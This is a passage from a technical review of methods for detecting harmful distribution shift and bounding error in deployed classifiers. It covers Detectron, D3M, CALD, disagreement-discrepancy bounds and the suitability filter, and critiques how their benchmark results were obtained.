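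The benign shift over time covered successive half-years up to the end of 2021, and the share of patients who died ranged from 2.95% to 4.5%. D3M raised few alarms, but Nguyen, Shui and colleagues report on their project page that monitors that measure the distance between distributions raised many, so the patients' data had changed detectably.

A weak monitor would also raise no alarm in that experiment, so the second experiment is needed to test whether D3M detects a harmful shift. It added patients over 85, of whom 7.82% died, compared with 0.82% of the younger source patients. D3M detected this shift, but so did all the other methods.

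The two experiments show that D3M can raise no alarm when a model keeps working and raise one when the model fails badly. However, they cover one prediction task, and the harmful shift was extreme. A moderate harmful shift, such as an increase in age of a few years, would be a harder test of whether D3M can distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones.

### The cost of each check

Calibrating the Detectron requires training up to 500 critics, up to five for each of 100 rounds, and the user has to repeat the calibration for each sample size. Each check after that requires up to five more critics. This is practical for small tabular models. Ginsberg and colleagues' tree-based heart disease model trains in under five seconds, so training 500 like it would take at most about 40 minutes. Large image networks need much more computation, although each critic needs only brief training. Ginsberg and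 colleagues argue that the extra computation is justified in high-risk uses such as health care and criminal justice.

D3M does almost all of its computation before deployment. Preparing it took less than 5 minutes for the heart disease data and less than an hour for the hospital records. But its results depend strongly on the settings, and finding good ones requires training many versions. Developers also have to build the Bayesian last layer into the model, so they cannot simply attach D3M to an existing classifier. It does not yet work for classifiers that consist of a prompt to a language model.

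### Groups that the source data neglect

A model trained to disagree can do so most easily on people who were rare in the source data, often people whom medicine and technology already serve badly. Ginsberg and colleagues trained a model on photographs of light-skinned celebrities and found that the Detectron quickly raised an alarm on photographs of other people. They warn that practitioners might respond to such alarms by withholding the model. If practitioners use a model at hospitals B and C but withhold it from hospital D because of an alarm, patients at hospital D may receive worse care.

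Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that a classifier that rejects inputs can refuse to serve some groups far more often than others. For example, commercial programs that classified gender from photographs were highly inaccurate for dark-skinned faces, probably because their developers had trained them on light-skinned ones. Rejecting uncertain inputs would reduce the errors but create this disparity. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning in such cases and recommend collecting more diverse data or, in some cases, not using machine learning at all.

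Ignoring the alarm would not help these groups either, since the model may really be less accurate for them. Both teams prefer better data to a better filter. An alarm about hospital D can help if it prompts the developers to collect outcomes there, which would show whether the model fails and provide the cases needed to improve it.

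## Do disagreement tests respond to harm or to any change?

A test may raise an alarm on 5% of unchanged batches and nearly all harmful shifts without responding to harm specifically, because a perfect detector of any change would get the same results. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues included maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard two-sample test, in their comparison of shift detectors for tabular models. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms on unchanged data, MMD detected seven harmful shifts 94% of the time on average, but it also raised an alarm 83% of the time on seven benign shifts.

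The Detectron's main comparison has this gap, and Nguyen, Shui and colleagues tested D3M on only one real benign shift. A detector can fail to flag a single benign shift for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when it is insensitive to the features that changed.

### Why CIFAR-10.1 can be both harmful and benign

To test on benign shifts, researchers must decide which shifts are benign, and they disagree even about standard benchmarks. In all the work on disagreement tests, researchers class the CIFAR-10.1 photographs, on which the Detectron's model lost 10 points of accuracy, as a harmful shift.

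The same CIFAR-10.1 photographs are benign for someone who is looking for attacks, because nobody tampered with them. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. For a security team using such a test, an alarm about the photographs would be false. Conversely, an attack that changes no predictions is benign for someone who monitors accuracy, but the security team would still want to know about it.

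USAD measures how widely a network's internal features spread across a batch of images and how much each image's features vary when random noise is added, then compares both with a clean reference set. It detected attacked CIFAR-10 images in every trial with batches of ten. It also raised an alarm on 3.8% of clean batches of 50, but those images came from the same distribution as the reference set. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the test checks for equal distributions, so benign shifts that alter the same features may also trigger it. Their limit on false alarms therefore doesn't cover clean photographs from a new source.

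### The model and the tolerance also matter

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues set the border between benign and harmful shifts at 4.8 points of accuracy, which equals √(ln 20 / N) for a sample of N = 1,280 cases. With four times as many cases, the border would fall to 2.4 points, and four of the seven benign shifts would count as harmful even though neither the data nor the model had changed.

Whether a shift counts as harmful also depends on the model. On one shift in the CelebA photographs of faces, TabPFN, one of the two monitored models, lost 4.5 points of accuracy, just under the cutoff for harmful. Drift-Resilient TabPFN, a version pretrained to cope with changing data, lost 7.3 points on the same shift. The main results use TabPFN's losses to judge alarms about the other monitored model, TabICL, so some of the alarm decisions counted as mistakes for TabICL may be correct.

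Tests that use the same named dataset can involve different shifts. The Hungarian heart patients were part of the source data in the Detectron's test but were the target data for TabPFN.

### How CALD works

TabPFN and TabICL are tabular foundation models, pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. They receive labelled examples and new cases in the prompt, and predict the outcomes of the new cases without further training. Training new copies of these models, as the Detectron does, would take far too much computation. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues designed CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement) to adjust only the decoder, the small final part of the network that turns internal features into class probabilities.

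CALD checks a batch of 128 unlabelled cases in four steps:

1. It puts 1,024 labelled source cases in the prompt and sets aside another 128 as the anchor set. It also records the model's predictions for the unlabelled batch.
2. It trains the decoder for 50 steps to predict the anchor outcomes correctly while contradicting its own recorded predictions on the batch. The second goal uses the Detectron's disagreement loss.
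3. It records the anchor loss, the average cross-entropy on the anchor set after this training, then restores the original decoder.
4. It compares this anchor loss with those from 50 earlier rounds on unchanged source batches, and raises an alarm if it is below their 5th percentile.

The Detectron counts how often a critic disagrees with the model, while CALD measures how much the disagreement interferes with getting the anchor cases right. In CALD, a low anchor loss is the warning sign. If the batch resembles the anchor set, contradicting the model on the batch also pushes the decoder towards wrong answers on the anchor cases, and the anchor loss stays high. If the batch lies elsewhere in the model's feature space, the decoder can change its predictions there with little effect on the anchor cases, so the loss can be low.

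For a small training step, the change in the anchor loss is approximately

−η × (‖gₐ‖² + gₐ·gₑ)

where η is the learning rate (the step size), gₐ is the gradient of the anchor loss and gₑ is the gradient of the disagreement loss. A gradient is the direction in which a loss rises fastest, and training moves the opposite way. Suppose ‖gₐ‖² is 1. If the two goals conflict and gₐ·gₑ is −0.8, the anchor loss falls by only 0.2η. If the goals don't interfere and gₐ·gₑ is 0, it falls by η.

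This mechanism measures whether the batch occupies the same region as the anchor set, not whether the predictions on the batch are accurate, so only experiments can show whether it tracks harm.

### Results on 14 shifts

Seven of the datasets are ordinary tables, and the other seven contain images or text that pretrained networks first turn into rows of numbers. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues compared CALD with 15 detectors that need no fine-tuning. These use the model's confidence, distances between features, two-sample tests or gradients. None is another disagreement test, so the results don't show whether CALD ignores benign shifts better than the Detectron or D3M.

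The table gives the share of shifted batches that triggered an alarm, with thresholds set for 5% false alarms on unchanged data. A negative loss means accuracy rose. The confidence detector uses the model's probability for its predicted class.

| Shift | Accuracy loss (points) | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL | Confidence | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adult income: men to women** | −9.4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
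| **Diabetes: emergency to elective admissions** | −2.3 | 92% | 100% | 36% | 100% |
| **Amazon: new reviewers** | 1.5 | 8% | 13% | 22% | 34% |
| **Credit default: university to graduate school** | 2.8 | 100% | 24% | 45% | 100% |
| **Folktables income: different US state** | 3.1 | 2% | 58% | 47% | 100% |
| **Bank marketing: before to after Lehman's collapse** | 4.4 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **CelebA: hair colour and gender paired differently** | 4.5 | 73% | 3% | 37% | 46% |
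| **Average of the seven benign shifts** | | 53% | 43% | 55% | 83% |
| **CivilComments: comments that mention identity groups** | 7.4 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 91% |
| **Camelyon17: new hospital** | 8.9 | 19% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| **Waterbirds: birds on unusual backgrounds** | 11.6 | 46% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| **CIFAR-10.1: new photographs** | 12.4 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 68% |
| **Heart disease: Cleveland to Hungary** | 15.6 | 71% | 71% | 74% | 100% |
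| **PACS: photographs to artwork** | 27.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Covertype: forests at higher altitude** | 83.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Average of the seven harmful shifts** | | 77% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

CALD is clearly more selective than MMD, but it still raises an alarm on about half of the benign batches. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues conclude that no other detector matches its tradeoff between detecting harmful shifts and ignoring benign ones. Part of their evidence uses the better of the two CALD versions on each dataset, but someone monitoring a single model does not have that choice.

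The averages support their conclusion for TabICL but not for TabPFN. With TabPFN, GradOrth, a gradient-based detector, found harmful shifts about as often as CALD (76%) and raised fewer alarms on benign ones (36%). With TabICL, CALD's advantage over the simple confidence detector comes entirely from the Adult dataset. On the other six benign shifts, CALD raised an alarm 50% of the time and the confidence detector 48%.

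CALD gave the right answer on Adult, where accuracy rose, because its signal was reversed. The anchor loss separated batches of women from batches of men perfectly, but it was higher for the women, and CALD raises an alarm only when the loss is low. The signal was also reversed for TabPFN on Folktables and TabICL on CelebA, and the reversed cases account for CALD's four lowest alarm rates. Accuracy fell in the Folktables and CelebA cases, so CALD should have raised alarms there.

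The comparison may also have been unfair to the other detectors. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues adapted the direction of these detectors' scores so that the AUROC never fell below 0.5. If the alarms used the same directions, the confidence detector could raise an alarm because the model had become more confident. That would explain its 100% alarm rate on Adult, where women's incomes were easier to predict because fewer women had high incomes.

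### Why benign shifts still trigger CALD

Moving cases between regions where the model is right does not raise the risk, but it can change how the two training goals interact. On the diabetes data, TabPFN's anchor loss ended near 0.75 with emergency admissions and near 0.4 with elective ones, although the model was slightly more accurate on the elective ones. This gap in anchor loss was about five times as large as the one on Camelyon17, where accuracy fell by 8.9 points.

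Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues also tested CALD on ten datasets in which they changed only the class frequencies. Accuracy barely changed, but CALD's AUROC for detecting the shift was at least 0.92 on seven of them.

Within a single type of shift, the strength of a disagreement test's signal can closely track harm. When the share of Waterbirds photographs with unusual backgrounds was gradually increased, CALD's AUROC rose from 0.5 to 1 as accuracy fell. But in a simulation with two features, benign shifts of 2.1 standard deviations or more also triggered alarms, while one of 0.7 was hard to detect. Signal strength therefore can't be used to compare harm across types of shift.

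### What the guarantees cover

A theorem gives conditions under which the average anchor loss is lower for shifted batches. After T training steps, the gap is at least

T × η × (γ − εB)

minus an error that is small if Tη is small. Here γ measures how strongly the two goals conflict on source data, ε limits how similar the shifted cases' features are to those of the anchor cases, and B is a constant that depends on the model and the data. The theorem guarantees a gap only if ε is below γ/B, which requires an extreme shift.

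This condition failed on all ten benchmarks where Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues estimated it. Estimates of ε ranged from 0.50 to 0.99, while γ/B never exceeded 0.0083 and was negative on eight benchmarks. The condition failed even on Covertype, where accuracy fell from 90% to 7%.

Measured directly during training, the conflict between the two goals was stronger on source data than on shifted data in nine of the ten benchmarks, which is good evidence for the proposed mechanism. But the difference was larger for the benign credit, diabetes and bank shifts than for the harmful Camelyon17 shift, which suggests that the test detects change in general rather than harm specifically.

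A separate guarantee limits the false alarm rate to about 7% (5% plus 1/51) with 50 calibration rounds, provided the user fixes all settings in advance. For the results in the table, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues chose a learning rate for each dataset and model by comparing training on source batches with training on batches they knew to be shifted. The guarantee therefore does not cover these results, and a user could not choose a learning rate this way before a shift had occurred.

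Fixing the learning rate at 0.001 lowered the average AUROC by only 0.005, but individual results changed much more. On CIFAR-10.1, TabICL's AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.769, while on Camelyon17, TabPFN's rose from 0.675 to 0.999. The false alarm rate averaged between 6.4% and 6.8% in four sets of trials on unchanged data.

### Adding a confidence check

To reduce unnecessary alarms, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues added a second condition based on the confidence drop. This is the average probability the model gives to the true outcomes of source cases, minus the average probability it gives to its own predictions on the new batch. If the probabilities are accurate in both settings, the confidence drop equals the loss of accuracy. The combined detector raises an alarm only if the anchor loss is low and the confidence drop exceeds its own threshold, so the second condition can only remove alarms.

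The test used TabPFN at the fixed learning rate. It included Camelyon17 twice, with different image encoders, for a total of eight harmful shifts. The rate of correctly raising no alarm on benign shifts rose from 0.50 to 0.83, while the detection rate on harmful shifts fell from 0.80 to 0.77. The table shows the average alarm rates and the rates for the datasets that best explain them.

| Shift | Anchor loss alone | Confidence drop alone | Both required |
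|---|---|---|---|
| **Diabetes (benign)** | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| **Credit default (benign)** | 100% | 38% | 38% |
| **CelebA (benign)** | 58% | 3% | 3% |
| **Bank marketing (benign)** | 77% | 100% | 77% |
| **Average of seven benign shifts** | 50% | 24% | 17% |
| **CIFAR-10.1 (harmful)** | 71% | 90% | 65% |
| **PACS (harmful)** | 37% | 100% | 37% |
| **Heart disease (harmful)** | 29% | 98% | 29% |
| **Average of eight harmful shifts** | 80% | 97% | 77% |

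The check removed all the alarms on the diabetes data and most of those on CelebA and credit default. It did not help with bank marketing, where the model's confidence fell sharply after the 2008 financial crisis. Accuracy also fell by 4.4 points there, so a user with a tolerance of 4 points would want that alarm.

The disagreement step appears to add little. The confidence drop alone (middle column) detected 97% of the harmful batches, 20 points more than the combined detector, and its alarm rate on benign batches was only 7 points higher. It also takes much less compute because it needs no fine-tuning, while CALD's 50 fine-tuning steps take 8.4 seconds per batch for TabPFN on a high-end graphics processor.

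Like margin density, the confidence drop misses harm when the model is confidently wrong. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues therefore treat the anchor loss as their main signal. But requiring both signals for an alarm does not solve this problem, because high confidence then prevents an alarm even when the anchor loss would trigger one.

### What a fair test must contain

These results suggest several requirements for testing a detector of harmful shift:

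- The test needs unchanged data, harmful shifts and several benign shifts that a two-sample test easily detects. The Amazon shift is a weak example, because even MMD usually missed it.
- Some harmful and benign shifts should be about the same size. In the example with three patient groups, moving 10% of all patients from group 2 to group 1 leaves the risk at 7.5%. The smaller shift in that example has the same total variation distance but raises the risk to 10%.
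- Researchers should choose the tolerance before the experiment and measure harm on the monitored model itself. They need enough labelled cases to tell on which side of the tolerance each shift falls, and should report the unclear ones separately.
- They should choose every detector's settings, threshold and alarm direction without using the shifts on which they will test it.
- They should report the alarm rate for each shift, since one dataset out of seven can change an average by 14 points. An AUROC of 1 on a benign shift shows only that the detector can recognize the change.
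- The comparison should include a simple monitor that raises an alarm only when confidence falls. A more complicated method should have to do better than that.
- The test should use the batch size planned for deployment and some larger ones, because a detector that ignores a benign shift with 128 cases may detect it reliably with 10,000.

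## Can the error on unlabelled data be bounded?

A disagreement test gives only a yes-or-no alarm, but a user who tolerates 5 extra points of error would rather have a number to compare with that tolerance. The number can be an estimate of the target error, which only has to be close on average over many shifts. It can also be an upper bound, which the error should not exceed on any particular shift, except with a small probability that the user sets in advance. A hospital is concerned only with its own shift, so an estimate's average accuracy over other shifts gives it little assurance.

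In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) tested four estimators on 11 image datasets. Average confidence estimates accuracy as the model's mean confidence in its predictions. Difference of confidences estimates it as the source accuracy minus the fall in mean confidence. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases below it equals the source error, then estimates the target error as the share of target cases below that threshold. Confidence optimal transport (COT) measures how far the predicted probabilities on the target data are from the source labels.

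ATC and COT missed the true accuracy by about 7 points on average. The four estimators overestimated accuracy in 70% to 88% of the shifts, whereas an unbiased estimator would do so about half the time. The overestimates grew as the true accuracy fell, so the estimators were least reliable when a warning was most needed.

### The classical divergence bound

Write dis_S(g, g′) for the share of source inputs on which two models g and g′ predict different classes, and dis_T(g, g′) for the same share on the target inputs. In 2010, Ben-David and colleagues published a bound that holds for every model h in a class of models:

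target error of h ≤ source error of h + max |dis_T(g, g′) − dis_S(g, g′)| + λ

The maximum, taken over all pairs of models in the class, is half the HΔH-divergence. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in the class can achieve.

The proof uses the model g* that achieves λ. Wherever h is wrong on the target data, either h disagrees with g* or g* is wrong too, so the target error of h is at most dis_T(h, g*) plus the target error of g*. dis_T(h, g*) exceeds dis_S(h, g*) by at most the maximum. h and g* can disagree on a source case only if one of them is wrong there, so dis_S(h, g*) is at most the sum of their source errors.

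The joint error λ accounts for concept shift. If a hospital adopts a new grading scale that changes the labels of 20% of its scans, no model can label those scans correctly under both scales, so λ is at least 20%. But nobody can compute λ without target labels, so users usually assume it is small.

The other difficulty comes from taking the maximum over all pairs of models. Some pair often disagrees on nearly all target inputs and almost no source inputs, which pushes the bound to 100% or more and makes it vacuous. Searching all pairs is also usually intractable for realistic models.

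The bound can be too high even for the simple blood-value model described earlier, which predicts death above a cut-off of 4. Suppose the true cut-off is also 4, and 30% of source patients have values below 2, 30% have values between 2 and 3, and 40% have values above 5. In one shift, all the patients with values below 3 move below 2. In another, they all move to between 2 and 3. The model makes no errors in either case, but the bound is 30% in both, because two cut-offs at the ends of the range that gained patients disagree on 60% of target patients and 30% of source patients.

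### Replacing the true labels with a critic

Rosenfeld and Garg's method, DIS², keeps the deployed model h fixed and varies only the second model. They define the disagreement discrepancy between h and another model g as

Δ(h, g) = dis_T(h, g) − dis_S(h, g)

Let y* be the true labelling rule, and assume it is the same for the source and target data. An error is a disagreement with y*, so dis_T(h, y*) is the target error and dis_S(h, y*) is the source error. It follows immediately that

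target error of h = source error of h + Δ(h, y*)

This is an exact equation, but the last term is unknown. Rosenfeld and Garg replace y* with a critic c trained to make the discrepancy as large as possible. If Δ(h, c) is at least Δ(h, y*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + Δ(h, c) + √((n_S + 4n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_S · n_T))

Here the source error and the discrepancy are measured on n_S source cases and n_T target cases that were not used to train the critic. Each source case adds 1/n_S, 0 or −1/n_S to the measured total, and each target case adds 1/n_T or 0. The square-root term allows for sampling error and comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of such bounded terms is likely to stray from its expected value.

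Suppose the source error is 8%, the critic's discrepancy is 12 points, and there are 5,000 source cases and 5,000 target cases. With a failure probability of 1%, the sampling term is 4.8 points, so the bound is 8 + 12 + 4.8, or about 25%. Ten times as many target cases would reduce the sampling term only to 4.3 points, while ten times as many source cases would reduce it to 2.5, because a source case can either raise or lower the total.

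In the blood-value example, ignoring sampling error, DIS² gives a bound of 0% when the low values move further below the cut-off. Any critic that disagrees with the model on all the target patients with low values must also disagree on all the source patients with low values, so the discrepancy is zero. But when the values move towards the cut-off, DIS² still gives 30%. A critic with a cut-off at 2 disagrees with the model on 60% of target patients and 30% of source patients. The source labels show that the critic is wrong about that 30% of source patients, but DIS² only subtracts the 30% from the 60% and doesn't rule the critic out.

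*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) also varies only the second model, but compares that model's disagreement with h on the target data to its error on the source labels. If the disagreement exceeds the error by at most μ for every candidate second model in the class, the target error of h is at most λ + μ. The bound no longer has a separate term for the source error of h. In the second blood-value shift, μ is again 30 points.

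### When the critic falls short

The bound assumes that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labelling. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that even a simple critic should have a larger discrepancy, because it is trained to contradict the model, while the true labels aren't chosen for that purpose. Their critics are linear functions of either the deployed network's internal features or its logits, the scores that the network converts into class probabilities. The true labelling need not be linear, as long as some linear critic has a discrepancy at least as large.

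This assumption is more plausible than expecting a confidence estimator to remain accurate, but Rosenfeld and Garg point out that it is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. Any reason to believe it therefore has to come from experience with other shifts, which is why they call the bound "almost" provable.

Labels can confirm the assumption afterwards. Among shifts with at least 500 target cases, Rosenfeld and Garg could confirm it almost beyond doubt for 56% when the critics used the features and 26% when they used the logits. The check was inconclusive for the remaining shifts.

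Domain-adversarial methods such as DANN are a predictable exception, because they train a network to produce similar features for source and target data. A critic with discrepancy Δ can distinguish the two datasets with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2 by classifying an input as target whenever it disagrees with the model. If no comparable classifier exceeds 55% accuracy after training, no critic can find a discrepancy above 10 points. But the network may have discarded information that determines the true labels, and its actual error may have risen by much more than 10 points.

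Concept shift is another exception. The new grading scale changes dis_T(h, y*) but not the images or the models' predictions, so the critic and the bound stay the same.

### Validity and tightness

The table gives Rosenfeld and Garg's results. The first three columns of numbers cover models trained without domain-adversarial methods. A prediction is valid if the true error does not exceed it. The gaps are in percentage points.

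| Method | Average gap from true accuracy | Valid | Average overestimate of accuracy when invalid | Valid for domain-adversarial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average confidence** | 10.6 | 12% | 11.8 | 2% |
| **Difference of confidences** | 10.5 | 17% | 12.2 | 2% |
| **ATC** | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 | 18% |
| **COT** | 6.9 | 26% | 8.5 | 18% |
| **DIS², features** | 28.1 | 100% | none invalid | 100% |
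| **DIS², logits** | 15.0 | 99% | 0.1 | 75% |
| **DIS², logits, no sampling term** | 8.3 | 76% | 7.2 | 42% |

DIS² on the logits is clearly the safest of the reasonably tight methods. Critics that use the features instead can disagree more freely with the model, which makes the bound safer but looser. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried restricting the features to a few main directions. Tighter restrictions tightened the bound but eventually made it invalid for many shifts.

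The last row of the table suggests that the sampling term sometimes compensates for a weak critic. Without the sampling term, a quarter of the bounds fail, by 7 points on average. Chance explains part of this, because some target sets had as few as 68 images. But misses of that size would be unusual by chance in sets of several thousand images.

A simple safety margin also achieves much of what DIS² does. Rosenfeld and Garg chose a fixed margin for each estimator that would have made it valid for 95% of shifts on all datasets but one, then applied the margin to the remaining dataset. COT with a margin was valid for 94% of shifts, and its average gap of 14.0 points was slightly smaller than DIS²'s. However, it overestimated accuracy by 6.5 points on average when it failed, while DIS² barely failed. Choosing the margin also requires labelled examples of many earlier shifts.

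### A bound as an alarm

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever the bound exceeds the source error plus a tolerance. With a source error of 8% and a tolerance of 5 points, the limit is 13%. With 5,000 cases on each side, the sampling term adds 4.8 points to the source error and brings the bound to 12.8%, so a discrepancy of 0.3 points is enough to trigger an alarm. With 500 cases on each side, the sampling term is 15.2 points, and the monitor raises an alarm on every batch with a discrepancy of zero or more.

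A loose bound therefore produces needless alarms. In the table, DIS² on the logits averages about 15 points above the true error, three times the tolerance in this example. An upper bound can show that a shift is benign but never that it is harmful, because a bound of 25% is compatible with a true error of 8%. Rosenfeld and Garg did not test DIS² as an alarm on benign shifts, but gaps this large would trigger alarms for many of them.

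An invalid bound can instead make a harmful shift look safe. Suppose the true error has risen to 20%, but the critic finds a discrepancy of only 2 points where the true labelling would give 12. With 5,000 cases on each side, the bound is 14.8%, which is too low but still high enough to raise an alarm. More data shrinks the sampling term but doesn't correct a weak critic. With 50,000 cases, that term falls to 1.5 points and the bound to 11.5%, so the hospital concludes that the model is safe.

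### Ignoring disagreement where the data overlap

In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) tried to tighten the bound. The critic is trained to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs, and these goals conflict where the two sets of inputs overlap. Mishra and Liu found that the resulting critics disagreed with the model more than necessary, even on source data.

The method trains a domain classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, then multiplies each target case's disagreement loss by the classifier's probability that the case comes from the target data. A target case that looks equally likely to come from either dataset gets half the weight of one that is clearly new. Source cases keep their full weight, which encourages the critic to agree with the model where the two datasets overlap.

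With critics on the logits and no domain-adversarial training, the average gap fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the share of valid bounds also fell, from 98.9% to 93.4%. The resulting failure rate of 6.6% is well above the 1% failure probability set for the bound. Mishra and Liu suspect that the domain classifier sometimes overestimates the overlap.

The method also needs a new assumption, that the deployed model's errors in the overlapping region make up no larger a share of the target data than of the source data. Mishra and Liu found that the two shares stayed nearly equal in 4,000 simulated datasets. But the covariance formula shows how the assumption can fail, because an input that is common in both datasets can still be more common in the target data. In the example with three patient groups, every group appears in both datasets, and the error rises from 7.5% to 10% because the group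 with the most errors doubles in size.

The weighting still responds to some such changes. With equal sample sizes and a perfect domain classifier, an ideal two-class critic would contradict the model on inputs that have become more than 1.62 times as common. If a group with a 30% error rate grows from 20% to 30% of patients, and the others have an error rate of 5%, the target error rises by 2.5 percentage points. But the group has become only 1.5 times as common, so the critic would agree with the model on every input and the discrepancy would be zero.

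### Losses that miss the strongest critic

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that existing training methods can produce critics that are too weak. The number of disagreements doesn't change smoothly with the critic's parameters, so training minimizes a smooth loss instead of maximizing the disagreement discrepancy directly. The paper proves that with three or more classes, minimizing the losses used by DIS² and the Detectron can produce a critic that doesn't maximize the discrepancy, even with unlimited data and a completely flexible model.

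Suppose there are ten classes and a certain kind of image is twice as common in the target data as in the source data. A critic can increase the discrepancy by contradicting the model on these images. But if source and target losses are weighted equally, the critic that minimizes the Detectron's loss gives the model's predicted class a probability of 33% and each of the other nine classes 7.4%. The predicted class is still the most probable, so the critic agrees with the model and the discrepancy does not increase.

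With ten classes and equal weights, this happens for all inputs that have become between 1 and 9 times as common, or between 1 and 1.8 times as common with the DIS² loss. The DIS² loss compares the score of the model's class with the average score of the other classes, although a contradiction only requires one other class to score higher than the model's class.

Marchant and colleagues propose a simpler loss for the target cases, −ln(1 − p), where p is the critic's probability for the model's class. In the example, the best value of p is again 1/3, but the critic can now put the remaining 2/3 on one other class and so predict a different class from the model. With two classes, all three losses are equivalent.

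They also state that minimizing the new loss always leads to the true maximum in the ideal case. But their proof assumes that any critic that agrees with the model gives the model's class a probability above one half, which is guaranteed only with two classes. In the example, a critic that spreads the remaining 2/3 of the probability evenly also minimizes the new loss and agrees with the model. Minimizing the new loss can therefore produce the strongest critic, but is not guaranteed to.

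In practice, the new loss usually produces stronger critics. It gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. For domain-adversarial models, it reduced the number of invalid bounds from 13 to 6. With either loss, however, when the chosen failure probability was small, the bounds failed more often than that probability allowed.

However, the new loss makes the bound even looser. In a second experiment by Marchant and colleagues, covering 17 shifts, the bound was on average 32 points above the true error with the DIS² loss and 41 points above with the new loss, which gave a useless bound of 100% in seven cases. On the CIFAR-10.1 photographs, where the true error was 9.3%, the bound was 19.4% with the DIS² loss and 28.7% with the new loss. The new loss also produced the only invalid bound, 44.2% for a true error of 46.5%.

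They also attacked the bound by very slightly altering some target images to raise the model's error without raising the critic's disagreement with it. With half the CIFAR-10.1 images altered, the error rose to 35.7%, but the bounds were only 20.2% with the DIS² loss and 28.5% with the new one. Rosenfeld and Garg's argument that nobody chooses the true labels to contradict the model does not apply when an attacker chooses the inputs.

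The Detectron has more power to detect shift when its critic is stronger. Marchant and colleagues repeated its heart disease test with five levels of severity instead of two classes. With the new loss, the AUROC for telling shifted samples from unchanged ones rose from 0.82 to 0.91 with 10 patients and from 0.91 to 0.98 with 20. With 50 patients, both losses gave nearly perfect results. The experiment included no benign shift, so it doesn't show whether the new loss also triggers more needless alarms.

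### The suitability filter

Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, ask a narrower question, whether accuracy has fallen by more than a margin m. Their method gives up the worst case and relies on an estimate of accuracy, with a statistical test to account for sampling error. It has three steps:

1. On labelled source cases that the model did not train on, a logistic regression learns to predict whether the model is right. Its inputs are 12 signals computed from the model's output, such as the highest class probability, the highest logit and the gap between the two highest logits.
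2. The regression estimates the probability of a correct prediction for each case in a separate source sample and in the unlabelled target sample. The average in each sample is the estimated accuracy.
3. A non-inferiority test compares the two averages. Its null hypothesis is that the estimated accuracy has fallen by more than m. If the test rejects this, the filter declares the model suitable, and otherwise the result is inconclusive.

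Like an equivalence test, this test assumes the model is unsuitable unless the data show otherwise, so the significance level limits the probability of wrongly declaring it suitable. The test needs far fewer cases than DIS². With a margin of 5 points and estimated probabilities that have a standard deviation of 25 points, 500 cases in each of the two samples are enough to approve an unchanged model about 94% of the time.

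This efficiency depends on the regression being calibrated on the target data, meaning that its average estimate equals the true accuracy there. Assuming covariate shift is not enough to ensure this, because different inputs can produce the same signals. Suppose a network is 80% confident about two kinds of X-ray, and is right about 90% of one kind and 60% of the other. In an equal mixture it is right 75% of the time. If the harder kind grows to 80% of the mixture, its accuracy falls to 66%, but the signals stay the same.

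Pouget and colleagues show that the margin can correct for known calibration errors. Suppose accuracy falls from 85% to 78%, but the regression estimates a fall from 85% to only 82%. The estimated fall of 3 points is within a 5-point margin, so the model passes the filter. Subtracting the 4-point overestimate from the margin leaves 1 point, and the model no longer passes. But measuring the overestimate requires labelled target cases, which can be used to measure accuracy directly, so the correction mainly helps if the same calibration error persists in later samples. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that no guarantee is possible if the calibration errors are unknown, and that the filter does not address label shift.

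They tested the filter without this correction, with a margin of zero and a significance level of 5%. On satellite images from new years and regions, its decisions were right 92% of the time, and it approved 1.8% of the target sets on which accuracy had fallen. A filter that never approved anything would have been right nearly 75% of the time, because accuracy had fallen in that share of the comparisons. Across nearly 29,000 comparisons on satellite images, including some with familiar years and regions, the tested filter approved none of the 8,400 cases in which accuracy had fallen by more than 3 percentage points. However, these comparisons reuse 46 groups of images and three trained models, so they provide much less evidence than as many independent tests would.

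The margin of zero also makes the task easier in one respect. On the satellite images, the regression often overestimated accuracy on the target data, and the overestimate grew as accuracy fell, but by less than the fall itself. A fall of 7 points might therefore look like a fall of 3. A filter with a margin of zero would still not approve the model, but one with a margin of 5 points would wrongly approve it. When Pouget and colleagues tried a 5-point margin, the filter wrongly approved models more often than it should have.

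A margin of zero would make a poor alarm, though, because the result would be inconclusive in about 95% of checks if accuracy had not changed and the estimates were exact. A user who wants few needless alarms therefore needs a positive margin, which makes calibration on the target data much more important.

The choice of signals matters too. On the satellite images from new years and regions, using only the highest logit gave correct decisions 92% of the time, the same as using all 12 signals, with fewer wrong approvals (0.8%). Using only the standard deviation of the logits led to wrong approvals for 81% of the sets on which accuracy had fallen.

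## How can risk be tracked continuously without false alarms piling up?

Once true outcomes arrive, a monitor can measure the model's error directly, without assuming that a critic or a confidence score reflects it. But a monitor that compares the error with a limit after every new case has many opportunities to raise a false alarm by chance.

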